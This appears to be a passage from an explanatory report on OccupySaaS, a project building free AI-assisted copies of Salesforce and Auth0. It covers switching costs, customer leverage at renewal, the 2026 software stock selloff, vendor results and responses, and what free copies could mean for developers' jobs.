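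Sharing the upkeep would change the result more than compatibility does. The Apache License allows anyone to run SalesCompel for paying customers. A host with 50 customers might need five engineers ($900,000), servers at $12,000 per customer ($600,000) and one security test ($25,000). That comes to $30,500 per customer instead of $127,000. The copy would then become cheaper at 63 seats, assuming the same migration and risk costs and excluding the host's profit. The host could also offer phone support at night and pay for an auditor's report.

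Salesforce's most dangerous competitor might be another company that hosts the free code for a fee. Its customers would still pay a subscription, but they could move the program to another host if the price went up.

### How a copy could lower prices without winning customers

Cornelißen calls ZeroAuthy a way to apply pressure, not yet a replacement. He thinks buyers gain a stronger position against vendors that charge per user or per login because one developer with AI agents could build a certified, Auth0-compatible server within weeks.

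When the coffee-machine supplier renews its contract, it should pay Salesforce no more than leaving would cost. That is $227,000 in the first table, so Salesforce could raise the price by 8% and the supplier would still do best to stay. If a host cut the cost of leaving to about $130,000, the supplier could ask for a discount of up to 38%. Salesforce would have good reason to agree to at least part of it, since keeping one more customer on servers it already runs costs it little. The supplier would then save money without installing the free copy.

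However, the customer's threat to leave has to be believable. Salesforce's salespeople know that SalesCompel can't record a possible sale, so mentioning it today wouldn't get anyone a discount. ZeroAuthy is a more believable threat, especially from a shop that has connected it to a test copy of its website and can show that everything works. But Auth0's customers have been able to threaten a move to Keycloak for years. Discounts are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often that threat has worked.

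Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in December that the company had lengthened its contracts across all types of customer, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026). Longer contracts also delay when customers can use a copy as leverage. A customer that has just signed for three years has to wait until the next renewal, however good the copy becomes.

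Small companies that buy a few seats online at the list price usually have nobody to negotiate with. They would benefit only if the vendor lowered that price for everyone.

### The share-price scare of 2026

Investors were worrying about AI copies well before OccupySaaS existed. On 12 January 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, and on 30 January it released 11 free plugins for jobs such as managing calendars and searching documents. Software shares fell sharply, and Information Age's *New AI tools tank software stocks* reports that they had lost about $1 trillion in market value since 28 January. Jeffrey Favuzza of the investment firm Jefferies called the selloff the "SaaSpocalypse", according to *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff*.

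*US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reports that investors feared companies would use AI to build their own applications at lower cost, which is close to OccupySaaS's idea. The S&P 500's software index lost more than 26% between late January and April. It began to recover in late June, and by 6 October it had reached its highest level since November 2025. Analysts had raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% to 20.6%.

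By late November the index was slightly down for the year again, as Herbert (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, reports in a Financial Times article translated into Arabic. Individual companies had done very differently:

| Company | What it sells | Share price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Logins, including Auth0 | Up 139% by 1 December |
| Palo Alto Networks | Computer security | Up 89% |
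| CrowdStrike | Computer security | Up 72% |
| Salesforce | CRM | Down more than 30% |
| Adobe | Software for designers | Down more than 30% |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | Down 58% |

OccupySaaS has made the most progress in copying Auth0, yet investors have more than doubled the value of Okta, which owns Auth0. They are buying shares in security firms because AI is making break-ins easier, and an unfinished login server written by strangers doesn't reduce the demand for security. Investors are much more doubtful about Salesforce, although SalesCompel, the project's copy of it, barely works.

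Share prices reflect what investors expect, so their fall in early 2026 doesn't mean that customers were leaving. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* reports an objection from Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America. Investors were selling the companies that build AI data centres because the spending might not pay off, and selling software companies because AI would destroy them. Although the article calls these fears incompatible, both could be right if AI became so cheap that it ruined software prices without earning its makers much. Free copies built with a $200 subscription would be an example.

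### The vendors' results and replies

Salesforce's latest figures show no sign of customers leaving in large numbers. Its revenue rose 13% from a year earlier to $11.63 billion in the quarter that ended on 31 October. Xinhua notes that $470 million of this came from Informatica, a data company Salesforce has bought. Without Informatica, growth was between 8% and 9%. Salesforce forecast growth of 8% to 10% for the next quarter, less than analysts had expected, and its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading.

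Okta's revenue grew by 12%. According to Ehsan, its contracts for future services grew by 17% to just over $5 billion. Its shares still fell by about 8% because its profit forecast disappointed investors who had paid a high price for them.

The quarter ended barely two weeks after OccupySaaS published its first code, so the project could not have affected either company's results. But those results do cover most of a year in which companies had capable AI agents and could have started replacing such services themselves.

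Neither vendor appears to have answered OccupySaaS with a price cut. Their replies to AI in general have been to sell more things that are hard to copy:

- **Connections to AI models.** On the day of its results, Salesforce announced ChatGPTforce, which lets salespeople update their records by talking to ChatGPT. It already had similar connections for Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Desiree Motamedi, a Salesforce executive, told reporters that the permissions and workflows companies have already set up carry over, as Wheatley reports. Those workflows are what SalesCompel can't run.
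- **More products.** Since June, Salesforce has agreed to buy the customer-service company Fin for $3.6 billion, the marketing company Braze for about $5.6 billion and another customer-service company, Cresta, for $2.7 billion. A customer who uses all of them would need several copies to leave.
- **Logins for AI agents.** Okta sells companies a way to give each agent an identity and limit what it can reach. Alspach (2026), in *Okta Sees ‘Breakout Quarter’ With Partners Amid Agentic Identity Push*, reports that Okta closed twice as many of these deals in the quarter as in all earlier periods together, though they are still a small part of its business.

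Salesforce has also begun to charge for the work its AI agents do, as well as for user seats. It launched the agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation and added a price of about ten cents per action in 2025. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that the company's agents and AI features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, up from 4 billion in an earlier period.

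Charging by the task protects Salesforce from a threat unrelated to copies. If AI lets 10 salespeople do the work of 15, their employer needs five fewer seats, even if it never considers leaving Salesforce. Benioff insists that seats are "durable". Salesforce would have less reason to charge by the task if it were sure of that, although it may simply want to be paid for a new product.

Some analysts think the fear of early 2026 was exaggerated. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, told Jose that the collapse had not come nearly as fast as some on Wall Street expected. Ben Preston of the investment firm Orbis told Herbert that AI will seriously disrupt some software companies but can't easily imitate those with their own data, specialist knowledge and long customer relationships. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test in the second half of 2027,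 when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat.

### Companies that built their own tools

People who expect AI to replace rented software often mention Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told investors that Klarna had stopped using Salesforce and would soon stop using Workday, a personnel system. Many journalists took this to mean that AI had replaced both.

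Siemiatkowski clarified in March 2025 that Klarna had gathered data from many separate services into its own systems, partly so that its AI could use the data. It had not replaced its software with a language model, and it still bought software from other companies. He doubted that most companies would do the same and thought it more likely that a few large vendors would take over the rest.

Klarna's departure therefore shows that a company with many engineers can leave Salesforce, but not that AI makes leaving easy. A coffee-machine supplier doesn't have those engineers.

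Surveys suggest that smaller replacements are common. Retool, which sells software for building internal tools, reported in early 2026 that 35% of the people it surveyed had replaced at least one rented tool with something their own team had built. Retool profits when companies build their own tools, and it probably surveyed people who were already interested in doing so. The 35% could also include people who replaced only a minor tool, such as a holiday calendar. Companies often rent dozens of services, so a third of them could each drop a small one with little effect on Salesforce.

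### Small software firms are more exposed

*Why are all the indie-friendly products dying at the same time?* (Williams, 2026) lists several products for developers and small businesses that were closing, including the note-taking app Mem and the payment service Lemon Squeezy. Williams, a software engineer, partly blames AI, because an agent can now build in minutes the kind of feature that once justified charging $15 a month, and adapt it to the user's taste.

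Another cause is funding. Many of these firms raised money easily up to 2021 but couldn't raise more in 2026, when investors preferred AI companies. Larger companies have also bought some of them (Stripe bought Lemon Squeezy) and can afford to give small customers a free plan. Nobody has separated the effect of AI copies from the other causes, and some of these firms might have closed without the copies.

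Still, small tools lack most of what protects Salesforce. Their customers have few automations to rebuild, and auditors don't ask about the tools. By the arithmetic above, a tool that one person can copy in an evening and run on a laptop costs almost nothing to run, so even $15 a month may be too much to charge.

Williams names several kinds of survivors, including profitable firms that never needed investors' money, such as the maker of the note-taking app Obsidian, as well as programs that people can host themselves and services that other programs use through an API. In *ZIRP-era startups are shutting in droves*, the writer and developer Werdmuller (2026) quotes Manuel Moreale, who similarly thinks the survivors are businesses that charged a reasonable price from the start. Werdmuller adds that founders will need smaller kinds of funding now that AI can replicate so much.

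OccupySaaS's method would work best against the smallest companies, although its members aim at the largest. If people move on from copying Salesforce to copying the product of a five-person firm that makes help-desk software, the protest will harm the kind of employer that might hire a laid-off engineer.

### Do free copies help laid-off developers?

The members present their work as proof of skill. "We still know how to ship," they write on their home page. A public program can impress an employer more than a CV does, but anonymous members can't claim it as their own without giving up their anonymity.

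Free copies could also create paid work. Someone has to install them, move the data and keep them running, and customers already pay for this kind of help with commercial products. Todd McKinnon, Okta's chief executive, told Alspach that customers are confused by the new AI products and want guidance from people they trust. BeyondID, which sets up login systems, has dozens of projects under way to move or modernize them for customers. A laid-off engineer who knows Auth0 well could offer to move companies off it.

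By a rough calculation, self-hosting might even employ more people than renting. If 1,000 companies with 120 seats each left Salesforce, it would lose $252 million a year. Salesforce takes in about $600,000 per employee, based on this year's forecast and the roughly 76,000 people it employed in early 2025, so the lost revenue corresponds to about 410 jobs of all kinds. The 1,000 companies would each need half of an engineer's time, equivalent to 500 full-time engineers in total.

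Those jobs exist because 1,000 separate servers are less efficient than one shared service. If hosting companies with 50 customers each took over the upkeep, they would need 100 engineers. If agents then halved the work, 50 would be enough. Both changes would make the copy cheaper and more attractive, so wider adoption would probably come with fewer engineers per company using it.

Optimists can point out that the number of programmers grew over the decades in which companies have used free operating systems and databases such as Linux and PostgreSQL. This free software made more projects affordable, and each project needed people to write the rest of the code. Downes hopes the platforms OccupySaaS opens up will have the same effect.

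With agents, the rest may need fewer people too. If one developer with agents can do the work of three, companies would have to want three times as much software to keep employing as many developers. Perhaps they will, since many small businesses still run on spreadsheets because custom software was too expensive. But ZeroAuthy also gives companies a reason to employ fewer developers. Apparently one person and some agents built most of a login server in three weeks, and a manager who reads that may well question whether the company needs twelve people on its own login team.

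The members also work for donations, and a hosting company could earn money from ZeroAuthy without paying them. The members could start their own hosting company and charge for support, as Red Hat has done with free software for decades, but customers would want to know who the members are.
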